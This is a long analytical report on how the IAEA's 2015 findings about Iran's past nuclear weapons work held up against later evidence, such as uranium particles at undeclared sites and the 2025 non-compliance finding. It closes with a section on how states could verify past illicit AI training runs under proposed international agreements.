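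His claim of absolute knowledge is harder to defend. US intelligence agencies had warned in 2007 that even their firmest judgements on the same history might be wrong. A speaker opening a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2015 accepted that much was known about Iran's past weapons work but added that "we can never know what we do not know". American knowledge would also have to be shared with inspectors to help them.

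When the Board closed the file, US officials described Iran's past in stronger terms than the Agency had. The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* (2015) reproduces their statements. Kerry said that Iran had "pursued a coordinated program of nuclear weapons-related activities until 2003". The US ambassador, Henry Ensher, told the Board that some relevant activities had continued "until at least 2009", whereas the Agency had said only that it had no credible indications of such activities after 2009. The United States still asked the Board to close the matter without a finding.

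### Iran's published rebuttal

Iranian leaders presented the outcome as an acquittal. Rouhani said the Board had admitted that Iran "has never deviated from its peaceful path", but the Board had made no such admission. Abbas Araghchi, a deputy foreign minister, told Iranian media that the assessment showed no sign of a military programme and called its reference to studies "not correct", according to RFE/RL (2015). Larijani, however, had defended the same studies as a right.

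Iran gave its formal answer in a summary dated 7 January 2016, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication du 7 janvier 2016 reçue de la mission permanente* (2016). Iran took the final assessment's omission of Article XII.C as confirmation that its programme had always been peaceful. The omission does not support that conclusion, because the Secretariat had left the legal judgement to the Board, which then declined to make one.

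Iran listed eleven points on which it thought the assessment agreed with it. Most are accurate, including those on diversion, the Gchine mine and the uranium at the Tehran laboratory, but the quotation about the explosives experiment is misleading. Iran quoted the Agency's correction about Marivan without the new location, and claimed that the Agency had confirmed that no experiment took place in the region. The Agency had changed the location it gave for the experiment but still held that the experiment took place.

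Iran then rejected the Agency's central conclusions, denying that any organisational structure or coordinated effort for weapons-relevant work had existed before or after 2003. Iran wrote that if the Agency meant research on dual-use technology, that research had always served civilian or conventional military purposes, and the NPT had never prohibited it. This is a reasonable defence of the detonator work, but it does not cover the modelling of a nuclear device, which the Agency did not regard as dual-use and which Iran denied having done.

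Iran also wrote that the real coordinated effort had been Operation Merlin, a secret US scheme that gave Iran flawed nuclear designs. The scheme shows that an intelligence service had been willing to fabricate nuclear documents for use against Iran. But those documents were meant to mislead Iranian engineers, so they are only weak evidence that anyone forged papers to mislead the Agency.

Iran ended by praising the experts on both sides and observing that experts can disagree. It said it had foreseen such disagreement during the Road-map negotiations and had therefore secured the right to submit its own assessment. The two sides had thus planned from the start for the file to end without an agreed account.

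### The argument over closure

Critics thought the Board had given up too early. The Institute for Science and International Security judged Iran's cooperation "certainly not sufficient" to close the file (quoted in Murphy and Nasralla, *U.N. Watchdog Decides to Close Nuclear Weapons Probe of Iran*, 2015).

The critics' most practical objection concerned future inspections. *John Kerry's Ludicrous Statements on Iran and Syria* (2015), from the Washington think tank FDD, called disclosure of past work essential if inspectors were to know where to look for violations. A full account would have given inspectors a baseline by identifying the engineers involved, the institutes they worked for, and the equipment they used and where it went. If several of those engineers later joined the same new laboratory, inspectors would have a reason to ask about it, when otherwise they might see only an ordinary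 university department.

The Agency kept the part of the baseline it had already collected, but the Board gave up much of its ability to complete the rest. Security Council resolution 1929, which had required Iran to give the Agency access to its people and documents, lapsed on the day sanctions ended in January 2016, and the Board's own demands lapsed with it. Inspectors could still ask about new evidence, but Iran no longer had to account for the 2011 Annex point by point.

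Supporters of closure doubted that keeping the file open would have led Iran to provide the missing account. Hibbs and Persbo quote a former Agency official who imagined Iran promising not to do these things again, but refusing to cooperate if it had to admit having done them. On this view, Iran would not make a full confession, so the Board was choosing between a nuclear deal and a longer stalemate. That is a fair reading after twelve years of inquiry, four of them following the 2011 Annex.

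They also thought that the deal gave inspectors more than a confession would have. Iran agreed to keep its stock of enriched uranium under 300 kilograms for 15 years, apply the Additional Protocol again, and accept monitoring of its uranium ore concentrate for 25 years. Amano put the cost to the Agency at 9.2 million euros a year. Kerry argued that these powers left the Agency "in a far better position" to pursue future concerns, and both he and Ensher stressed that closure did not bar new inquiries. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran's Past Weaponization Activities Unsurprising* (2015) treated the report on past work as no surprise and said the task now was to put the deal into effect.

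This argument is strong for uranium, which inspectors can measure. As ElBaradei had reasoned in 2005, a country denied the nuclear material cannot have a weapon. The argument is weaker for research. The JCPOA banned weapons research, but most of the monitoring measures listed in its main text concern uranium and centrifuges. They also include a 15-year procedure for settling disputes over access, which inspectors could use if they suspected a particular laboratory. But to know which laboratory to suspect, they would need to know who had done the earlier work and where, and Iran had not told them.

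Some people also feared, as Hibbs and Persbo reported, that settling the past privately between Iran and the powers would set a bad precedent for other states. The Board tried to prevent this by affirming that the IAEA's monitoring of the JCPOA should not set a precedent for its standard practices. That may limit legal arguments, but it does not control what other governments conclude. A government with a similar past could see that Iran had denied everything and still had its file closed, but also that Iran had first spent nearly a decade under UN sanctions and then had to give up much of its enrichment capacity.

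## How the 2015 findings fared against later evidence

According to member states, staff compiled records as the AMAD Plan wound down. When the Board closed the file in December 2015, nobody outside Iran had reported seeing those records. A little over two years later, Israel announced that it had them.

### The archive

On 30 April 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said that Israeli agents had removed a secret nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. He described about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on 183 compact discs, including blueprints, photographs and videos from the AMAD Plan. The earlier alleged studies documentation had run to over a thousand pages. Netanyahu also said that Iran had planned to build five warheads for its missiles. Such a plan goes well beyond feasibility studies, the stage at which the Agency had said the work stopped.

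The next day, the IAEA (2018) repeated the main findings of the final assessment in a spokesperson's statement, including the one about feasibility studies. It added that it evaluates all the safeguards-relevant information it has but does not discuss it in public. One day was far too short to check so much material, so the statement was not a judgement on the archive.

Israel let several groups of outsiders read parts of the archive. In January 2019 researchers from Harvard's Belfer Center examined a selection in Israel. They concluded that senior Iranian officials had decided in the late 1990s to manufacture nuclear weapons, and that the work had gone further than outsiders had understood. They also wrote that the archive did not settle what Iran had planned after 2003.

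Readers like these could judge whether the documents made sense and agreed with earlier evidence, but they could not establish where the papers had been before Israel had them. The alleged studies documentation had raised the same problem. The archive made the problem worse for sceptics, because Porter had suggested that Israel forged the earlier papers, and anyone who accepts his theory will count the two collections as one source. But when documents name places, inspectors can also check them by going there and taking samples.

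### Uranium at undeclared locations

In 2019 the Agency began asking Iran about possible undeclared material and activities at places Iran had never declared. It could also collect new evidence about the weapons file, because Iran had been applying the Additional Protocol again since January 2016 as part of the nuclear deal for which the Board had closed that file.

The Agency concentrated on four locations. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (26 February 2025), inspectors visited Turquzabad in 2019 and Varamin and "Marivan" in 2020, and found uranium particles from human processing at all three. The Agency concluded that nuclear material had been present at each location, but did not know where the material was now. It took no samples at the fourth, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had levelled the ground there in 2003 and 2004.

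In September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment in Turquzabad, a Tehran district of warehouses and scrap yards. From early November, the Agency saw in commercial satellite images that the site was being scraped and landscaped. Its inspectors took samples in February 2019 and still found natural, slightly depleted and low-enriched uranium, with traces of an isotope that forms in reactors. At Parchin, by contrast, cleaning had made the negative samples nearly worthless as evidence.

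The Agency concluded that shipping containers at Turquzabad had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. It assesses that some of the containers left the site intact in 2018 for an unknown destination. Iran says workers dismantled all of them on site. In August 2023 Iran offered to supply information on where the pieces went, but it had not done so by February 2025.

Some of the containers had come from Varamin, where the Agency assesses that Iran ran an undeclared pilot plant between 1999 and 2003. Workers there processed uranium ore and, on a laboratory scale, converted uranium into two compounds used in preparing it for enrichment. One of them is green salt, the subject of a project in the alleged studies documentation. Porter had doubted that the military would work on uranium conversion when the civilian organisation already had a process. The Agency found the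 samples consistent with conversion, which suggests that somebody outside the declared programme worked on it. The samples cannot show who it was or whether the green salt papers are genuine.

The Agency relied on other information for the link to the military. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) reports the Agency's assessment that the Physics Research Centre, the defence body at Lavisan-Shian, set up Varamin in 1997. When Iran closed the plant in late 2003 and early 2004, staff sorted the equipment by how contaminated it was and whether they still needed it. They filled 13 containers and marked five as essential. This suggests that the organisation expected to use the equipment again, or at least wanted to keep that option.

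Iran says that Varamin extracted sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until the business became unprofitable in 2004. The Agency found no trace of the salt. Iran replied that this does not prove the salt was never there, which is fair, because sodium sulphate dissolves in water and the Agency took its samples sixteen years after extraction stopped. Iran's explanation still does not account for the uranium.

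The name "Marivan" is misleading. *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) places the bunker at the test area in Abadeh, hundreds of kilometres from the town of Marivan. This would explain why the Agency changed its description of the location in 2015. If inspectors had accepted Iran's earlier offer to visit Marivan, they would probably have found nothing there.

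The Agency assesses that Iran set off explosives at the Abadeh site to test shielding for neutron detectors. Iran says the area was a disused mine where it destroyed old and faulty munitions. In 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium in samples from the site. The Agency then classed the matter as "no longer outstanding at this stage", but did not change its view of what Iran had done there.

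The Agency had also called the question of Lavisan-Shian "no longer outstanding" in January 2022, after concluding that Iran had processed undeclared natural uranium metal there. It said it was not pursuing the matter further because Iran was supplying too little information and had cleared the ground, and because too much time had passed. Iran could therefore have a question removed from the Agency's list of outstanding issues partly by making it impossible to answer. According to Albright and colleagues, the Agency made clear in May 2025 that "no longer outstanding" does not mean "resolved".

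### The laboratory gap reopens

In 2014 the Agency attributed the uranium shortfall at the Tehran laboratory to measurement uncertainty. Iran later sent the laboratory's uranium metal and solid waste to its conversion plant at Esfahan and dissolved them. It declared 302.7 kilograms, and in March 2022 the Agency found that this did not match the amount it had verified.

Iran corrected its accounts in February 2024. The correction moved the discrepancy from the conversion plant back to the laboratory, because the waste had contained less uranium than Iran declared in 2003 and 2004. In May 2024 the Agency told Iran that measurement errors could not explain the gap. In August and September it said the missing amount was larger than it had previously stated. Iran replied in October, and again in November, that the Agency's evaluation was "not correct".

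A likely reason for the change is that inspectors can measure uranium in a solution more accurately than uranium scattered through drums of mixed waste. If the error is 10 kilograms, as in the earlier illustration, and the threshold is twice the error, inspectors would notice a loss of 10 kilograms about one time in six. With an error of 2 kilograms, they would notice it almost every time.

In May 2025 the Agency connected the gap to Lavisan-Shian. According to Albright and colleagues, it assessed that the uranium metal used there came from about 10 kilograms of undeclared metal that Iran had made in the laboratory's experiments. The Agency could not determine whether Iran had used the metal up, mixed it with declared material or kept it. The assessment fits the member states' earlier report that the AMAD Plan had kilograms of such metal available, but not their claim that the plan left it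 unused.

Iran objects that inspectors have had the laboratory's material under seal since 2003, but the seals do not cover the three years after the experiments ended in 2000.

### The assessment of 31 May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked for "a comprehensive and updated assessment" of undeclared nuclear material in Iran. The Agency delivered it on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/2025/25). The Agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin, Marivan and other possible related locations had been part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran carried out until the early 2000s, and that some of the activities used undeclared nuclear material.

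Accounts of the assessment name different sets of three sites. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Rafael Grossi, who succeeded Amano as Director General in 2019, applied the conclusion to Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, where his inspectors had found uranium. The passage from the report quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran is boosting its enriched uranium stockpile, UN watchdog says* names Lavisan-Shian instead of Turquzabad. This list makes better sense, because Iran used Turquzabad as a store from 2009 to 2018, after the programme had ended. The BBC's *Iran significantly growing uranium stockpile, warns UN nuclear agency* lists Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad as the sites of undeclared nuclear activities. It leaves out Marivan, where the Agency assesses that Iran planned to use nuclear material but has no information that it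 did.

In 2025 the Agency again used the word "structured", which it had used in 2011 and dropped in 2015. It still did not call the programme a weapons programme or, according to Albright and colleagues, mention the AMAD Plan. A Reuters report, published by Malaya as *Damning IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, described the conclusions as "more definitive" than earlier ones, though many of the individual findings were old.

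In the passage the Monitor quotes, the Agency wrote that Iran's "lack of answers and clarifications" had led it to this conclusion. Silence alone is weak evidence of a programme, since Iran also refused to discuss conventional weapons work. Grossi gave a better basis when he told the Board that the Agency had reached the conclusion by evaluating all the information it had. On that basis, Iran's failure to offer a credible alternative is some evidence of a programme, because the Agency had uranium particles that needed explaining.

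Several details go beyond the Agency's 2015 conclusions. Albright and colleagues report the Agency's assessment that in 2003 Iran used natural uranium at least twice to make neutron initiators at Lavisan-Shian, then tested them inside scaled-down explosive systems. The Agency also assesses that Iran carried out four tests at Marivan with full-scale versions of the explosive system that would compress a weapon's core. Iran was also preparing a test that would have included nuclear material, though the Agency does not know whether it took place. A neutron detector housing that Iran had developed at Lavisan-Shian was identical to one it used at Marivan, which links the two sites.

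If this is right, Iran was building and testing parts, and the 2015 description of "feasibility and scientific studies" was too mild. The Agency also mentioned "capabilities", but few readers in 2015 would have understood that word to cover tested initiators and preparations for a test with uranium, even if it arguably includes component tests.

The Agency did not find that the programme was still running. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy* stresses the Agency's statement that it had "no credible indications" of an ongoing undeclared programme of this kind, and notes that US intelligence agreed. Its author, Kelsey Davenport, argues that the Agency was accounting for nuclear material, not reopening the weapons file, and that Iran could answer its questions without confessing to weapons work. This describes the Agency's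 legal position accurately, but in practice Iran would have found it hard to account honestly for the metal from the laboratory without disclosing its use.

Albright and colleagues thought the Agency had done too little. They say the Agency holds the entire archive, which covers roughly fifteen other major sites, but did not set the four locations within a full history. They particularly object to the omission of Fordow, an enrichment plant they say Iran began building under the AMAD Plan to make weapon-grade uranium. They also consider the word "structured" misleading because they believe the weapons work continued after 2003 in a smaller and better hidden form. These claims rest on their own reading of the archive, and the Agency has not adopted them.

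They also report that the Agency found conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential Agency documents, including questions that inspectors meant to ask. The Agency did not explain how Iran got them. Iran's explanations since 2019 deserve less weight because it may have had time to prepare them.

### Iran's reply

Iran responded on 3 June 2025 with the explanatory note that mentions Abadeh, arguing that the Board had closed these matters in December 2015 and that the new report "clearly" contradicted the final assessment. The two documents do conflict, as the Varamin plant and the laboratory gap show. But in its 2015 resolution the Board ended its consideration of one agenda item and did not release Iran from its duty to declare nuclear material.

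Iran also complained that the Agency had covered four locations when the Board had asked about two, but the Board's request for an assessment of "past and present outstanding issues" was broad enough to include all four. Iran had even less basis for listing uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian among the Agency's "new claims", since the Agency had given it that assessment in January 2022. Iran may be right that the Agency had never raised some other points with it, such as the neutron initiators and the equipment at Varamin. If so, Iran had no chance to respond before the Agency published them.

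Iran's main objection was that the Agency's assessments of the four locations relied entirely on documents and claims supplied by Israel, which it described as an enemy that had assassinated Iranian scientists. Iran also called the photographs of neutron detectors at Marivan inauthentic. The objection is serious for the Agency's findings on initiators and explosive tests, which outsiders cannot check, but it does not apply to the particles, which the Agency's own inspectors collected.

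Iran had a different explanation for the particles. In June 2023 it said that it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find where they came from. Two years later it said that its security authorities had found further clues of sabotage, which it had presented to the Agency's deputy head for safeguards on 28 May, three days before the Agency issued the report. On this account, somebody contaminated Turquzabad and Varamin to incriminate Iran.

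Sabotage is conceivable, because agents who could take an archive out of one Tehran warehouse could presumably have carried uranium dust into another. But planting the evidence would have been complicated. The agents would have needed several kinds of uranium at Turquzabad, including some that Iran International describes as enriched to 19 per cent (Iran's note gives 18) and that the Agency cannot trace to a source, as well as particles at Varamin that suggested conversion. The best evidence against sabotage is a match that the Agency reported between particles at Turquzabad and at the Tehran laboratory, whose material was under seal. Iran says it has received no information about this match.

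How far the particles support the documents depends mostly on how likely sabotage is. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts at even odds on whether the documents are genuine. If they are genuine, inspectors find processed uranium 70 per cent of the time, allowing for cleaning. If they are forged, inspectors find it by accident 1 per cent of the time, and there is also some chance that somebody planted it. If that chance is 5 per cent, finding uranium makes the documents about 92 per cent likely to be genuine (0.70 against 0.06). If it is 30 per cent, they are about 69 per cent likely to be genuine (0.70 against 0.31). Even a reader who takes sabotage quite seriously should therefore trust the documents more than before.

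### The Board's finding of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for the first time since 2005. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The Board cited Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and in time over undeclared nuclear material and activities. It also found that the Agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material". This second finding does not require inspectors to show that Iran moved anything to a weapon.

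In the preamble to the resolution (IAEA, 2025), the Board regretted that Iran had impeded verification, sanitised locations and repeatedly failed to give technically credible explanations for the uranium. The finding therefore rests on undeclared material and poor cooperation. The Board did not rule that Iran had worked on a weapon, or that such work would have broken the safeguards agreement or the NPT.

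In 2025 the Board had evidence of uranium at three undeclared locations. It could therefore find Iran in non-compliance without settling the lawyers' dispute over whether research that uses no nuclear material can breach a safeguards agreement. It had made its 2005 finding on similar grounds. In 2015 the Board had evidence of modelling and detonator work, and an empty building at Parchin, and it made no finding of non-compliance.

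The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council that day. Albright and colleagues had urged it to, while the Arms Control Association had warned that even a censure might damage the ongoing talks between Iran and the United States.

### Inspectors lose access

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities from the next day, 13 June 2025, until 24 June. The United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The Agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency.

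The attacks also prevented the inspection of a plant that nobody from the Agency had seen. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, relays a Reuters report that Iran had told the Agency on 12 June about a new enrichment plant at Esfahan. Inspectors were due there on 13 June. The Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on procedures for resuming inspections. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the Agency stopped its work a second time. Between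 then and early June inspectors reached only the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA reported that Iran did not engage with it at all during that period on the unresolved questions from 2025.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Accounts differ on which finding led to the referral. The Straits Times traced it to a finding made in June 2025, while the Arms Control Association describes one made in June 2026, after Iran refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. Neither account gives past weapons work as the reason.

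Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis". Russia and China can each veto Security Council action, so the Arms Control Association thinks it is unlikely. The Council's earlier sanctions resolutions, which the nuclear deal had only suspended, had already returned to force in 2025 when the deal collapsed. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said the strikes had made safe access to the damaged facilities "materially impossible".

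In its report of 13 November 2026 the Agency wrote that it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the Agency asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return. They had visited only Bushehr, in September. Since June 2025 the Agency has not been able to check Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, about 440 kilograms. The Iranian news site Tabnak fairly points out in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) that the report does not prove diversion. On 18 November Grossi repeated that he could not confirm that Iran's programme was peaceful. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that an Iranian deputy foreign minister had just said that inspectors could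 not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

### The 2015 findings one by one

The findings that weakened after 2015 were mostly the reassuring ones, in which the Agency had said that something was absent, small or unfinished. It had based them on the information it had at the time, and it later received better information. Most of them also concerned nuclear material, which inspectors can sample and weigh. Findings about calculations, detonators and missile drawings changed little, because the later investigation traced uranium, which such work need not involve. In the table, "confirmed" means that the Agency's later assessment supports the finding. Iran still rejects most of the findings.

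| Main finding in 2015 | Later evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Iran carried out weapons-relevant work as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. | The Agency assessed in 2025 that three linked locations belonged to a structured programme. | Confirmed |
| The work after 2003 was not part of a coordinated effort. | The Agency dated the structured programme to the early 2000s or before. Albright and colleagues say that the work continued in a hidden form. | Confirmed by the Agency, but disputed |
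| The work did not go beyond feasibility and scientific studies and certain capabilities. | The Agency assessed that Iran had tested neutron initiators and full-scale explosive systems in 2003. | Weakened |
| Iran had no undeclared fuel cycle beyond what it had declared late. | Inspectors found uranium at Varamin, which the Agency assesses was a pilot conversion plant. | Weakened |
| Any nuclear material in the AMAD Plan was within the uncertainties of accounting. | The Agency found a gap at the Tehran laboratory that measurement error could not explain. | Weakened |
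| There were no credible indications of diversion linked to the military dimensions. | The Agency assessed that Iran had used undeclared uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian. | Weakened |
| One indicator that Iran had made neutron initiators was weaker than previously thought. | The Agency assessed that Iran had made initiators on at least two occasions. | Weakened |
| There were no credible indications of weapons-relevant work after 2009. | Iran stored equipment from the old programme until 2018. The Agency had no credible indications in 2025 of an ongoing structured programme. | Never tested directly |
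| Iran modelled a nuclear device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009. | Uranium sampling cannot check calculations. | Never tested |
| The evidence did not support Iran's account of the Parchin building. | Albright and colleagues place some initiator tests there, but they cite no new samples. | Never tested further |
| The detonators had features relevant to a nuclear device and growing other uses. | The later investigation did not turn on their purpose. | Never tested |

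## What the case suggests for judging past illicit AI training

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement banned or limited the training of AI models, so nobody has had to judge an illicit training run, meaning one that breaks such an agreement. Several groups of researchers have drafted limits and studied how states could check them, mostly to catch violations while they are under way. Iran's case raises the harder question of how to judge a violation that ended years ago and that the accused state denies.

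### Existing rules and proposed ones

GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026) describes AI regulation as fragmented, with no binding international agreement when the Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation, began negotiating one in 2022. The resulting convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not cap AI training.

Since then governments have mostly agreed to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries would start regular exchanges. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, these are meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI,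 but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The French-led safety declaration described in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* is voluntary. UN talks on autonomous weapons produced only an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

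Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supports the proposal but asks whether companies, governments or an independent body would monitor compliance. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, think independent auditors could check limits on the development of the most advanced models.

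*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to halt work towards superhuman AI. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would apply only to new training, but it is strict, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, already took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

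A limit on AI training measured in FLOP would avoid one of the problems in Iran's case. Lawyers disagreed about whether computer studies of a weapon could count as manufacturing one, and the Board never decided. To enforce a FLOP limit, inspectors would only have to establish how large a training run was and when it took place. But Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that could lead to superhuman AI, and would verify compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have to work out what people had been studying and why, as they did in Iran.

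### What verification research says about the past

Researchers who study verification mostly ask whether a state is complying now. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examine five families of possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary of their work describes an ideal scheme as one that shows a state "is indeed following" the rules while protecting both sides' secrets. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* adds that the team deliberately made pessimistic technical and political assumptions. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) also stresses tools that would not require states or companies to reveal secrets. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the Agency's methods with possible AI equivalents one at a time.

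*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how checking would work. It adapts the Agency's distinction between correct and complete declarations. Inspectors would check that a state's declared uses of AI chips were accurately described and complied with the rules, and then that it had no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The scheme covers activity on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

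Most of their methods work only if equipment was installed before the training run. In a footnote, they suggest one that looks backwards, in which inspectors might securely save the programs a state declares and analyse them again when methods improve. A state that deceived inspectors today would then have to worry about being caught later. This would help expose a false declaration, but not a run that the state never declared.

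*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) recommends future work on how to react to confirmed non-compliance, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves to future work how an international AI body should make its core decisions. Iran's case is more informative on these questions than the AI research is.

### What a past run would leave behind

In 2020 inspectors found uranium at Varamin, about sixteen years after Iran had closed the plant there. An AI training run leaves no comparable residue, so evidence of an old run would consist of equipment with other uses, records that somebody chose to keep, and people's memories.

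AI chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium. Baker and colleagues prefer to count chips rather than electricity, data or algorithms, because chips are relatively specialised and take up a lot of space. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies are involved in making chips. Purchase and shipping records could therefore reveal, years later, that a state had more chips than it declared.

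Records of chip purchases would show only what a state could have done. Undeclared uranium breached Iran's safeguards agreement whatever Iran did with it, whereas companies use the same chips to run legal models and scientific simulations. A purchase record would therefore be weaker evidence, closer to Iran's enquiry about a high-speed camera than to the uranium particles found at Varamin. A treaty could change this by making it a breach to have unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues would ban any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would have cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Even under such a treaty, chips bought before it took effect would be hard to trace, and an inspector could not tell which model an old chip had trained unless the manufacturer had built in a secure log.

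Electricity records, like the satellite images of Parchin, can show that something large was there without showing its purpose. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws one kilowatt, including its share of cooling, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 70 gigawatt-hours, and one of 10²⁴ FLOP about 0.7 gigawatt-hours. An electricity company might keep the bills for years, and the data centre operator could not alter or destroy them, though the government might be able to.

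The pattern of power use over time may also help inspectors distinguish training a model from running one. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably be difficult if the operator were a government trying to mislead inspectors. A monthly bill would not show the pattern, so inspectors would need a more detailed record made at the time.

Data-centre logs could identify the training run itself, including its code, data, chips and dates. They are equivalent to the AMAD Plan records in the archive that Israel took from Tehran. Deleting a log takes far less effort than clearing out a warehouse, and an operator may delete logs routinely.

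How long operators keep data would largely determine whether anyone could investigate past training. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could store sensitive data for a short period, "perhaps days", especially when inspectors find no discrepancies, because users may not want companies to keep confidential data such as medical records or classified material. Cost matters much less, since they estimate that storing usage data for a month would add around 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it. A treaty could require operators to keep less sensitive records, such as which chips ran which job, for much longer than users' data.

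The people who worked on a training run are the evidence most likely to last. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably omit people who built or maintained the data centres. A large secret project would also need managers, suppliers and finance staff. To let any of them speak safely, a treaty could require employees to make regular private visits to an office that the inspectors control, so that a visit would not mark anyone out as an informant.

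The Agency had much less access in Iran and never reported interviewing the head of the suspected work. Even if inspectors had better access, a government could limit a banned project to a small, loyal group, and AI systems that write code may reduce the number of people it needs. Former employees may have moved abroad, where they are easier to interview but their accounts are harder to verify. The dispute over Vyacheslav Danilenko's work in Iran shows that a single witness's account may settle little.

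A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Unlike enriched uranium, weights can be copied, and they can be erased without leaving anything to sample. If a state deleted a banned model in front of inspectors, they could not know whether it had kept a copy. A successful illicit run would leave a finished product that the state could still be using years later. This makes a past run more dangerous than much of the suspected work in Iran, which may have left the country with knowledge and some components.

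Finding the model would not settle whether its training was illicit either. Algorithms improve, so a model trained below the limit next year may outperform one trained above it today. The owner could also claim to have trained the model before the treaty, or to have built it by modifying someone else's released model. Baker and colleagues point out that testing a public AI product does not reveal its training history or anything about models the state keeps private. An inspector would still need the logs to establish the size and date of the training run.

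### How much an accounting error could hide

Inspectors could also use compute accounting, in which they estimate how much computing a data centre did, subtract what the declared work required, and ask the operator to explain the rest. Like the uranium accounting at the Tehran laboratory, this method can miss small discrepancies because of measurement error.

A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year (10⁵ chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds). If inspectors could account for this total to within 3 per cent, as much as 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could go unexplained without raising suspicion.

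| Size of undeclared run | Share of the year's total | Time needed on 10,000 of the chips | Hidden by a 3 per cent error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.08 per cent | 3 days | Yes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.8 per cent | 29 days | Yes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 per cent | 289 days | No |

These figures are based on an error of at most 3 per cent. If 3 per cent is instead the typical error, and inspectors raise an alarm only when a discrepancy reaches twice that, as in the uranium example, they would detect the run of 10²⁶ about 74 per cent of the time. They would detect the run of 10²⁵ about 4 per cent of the time, barely more than the false alarm rate of 2 per cent.

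The error also grows with the size of the industry. In a country with ten such data centres, a 3 per cent error would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to hide a run of 10²⁶. To enforce the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ limit by accounting alone, inspectors would need an error below 0.08 per cent at just one of these sites. Scher and colleagues would initially also give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

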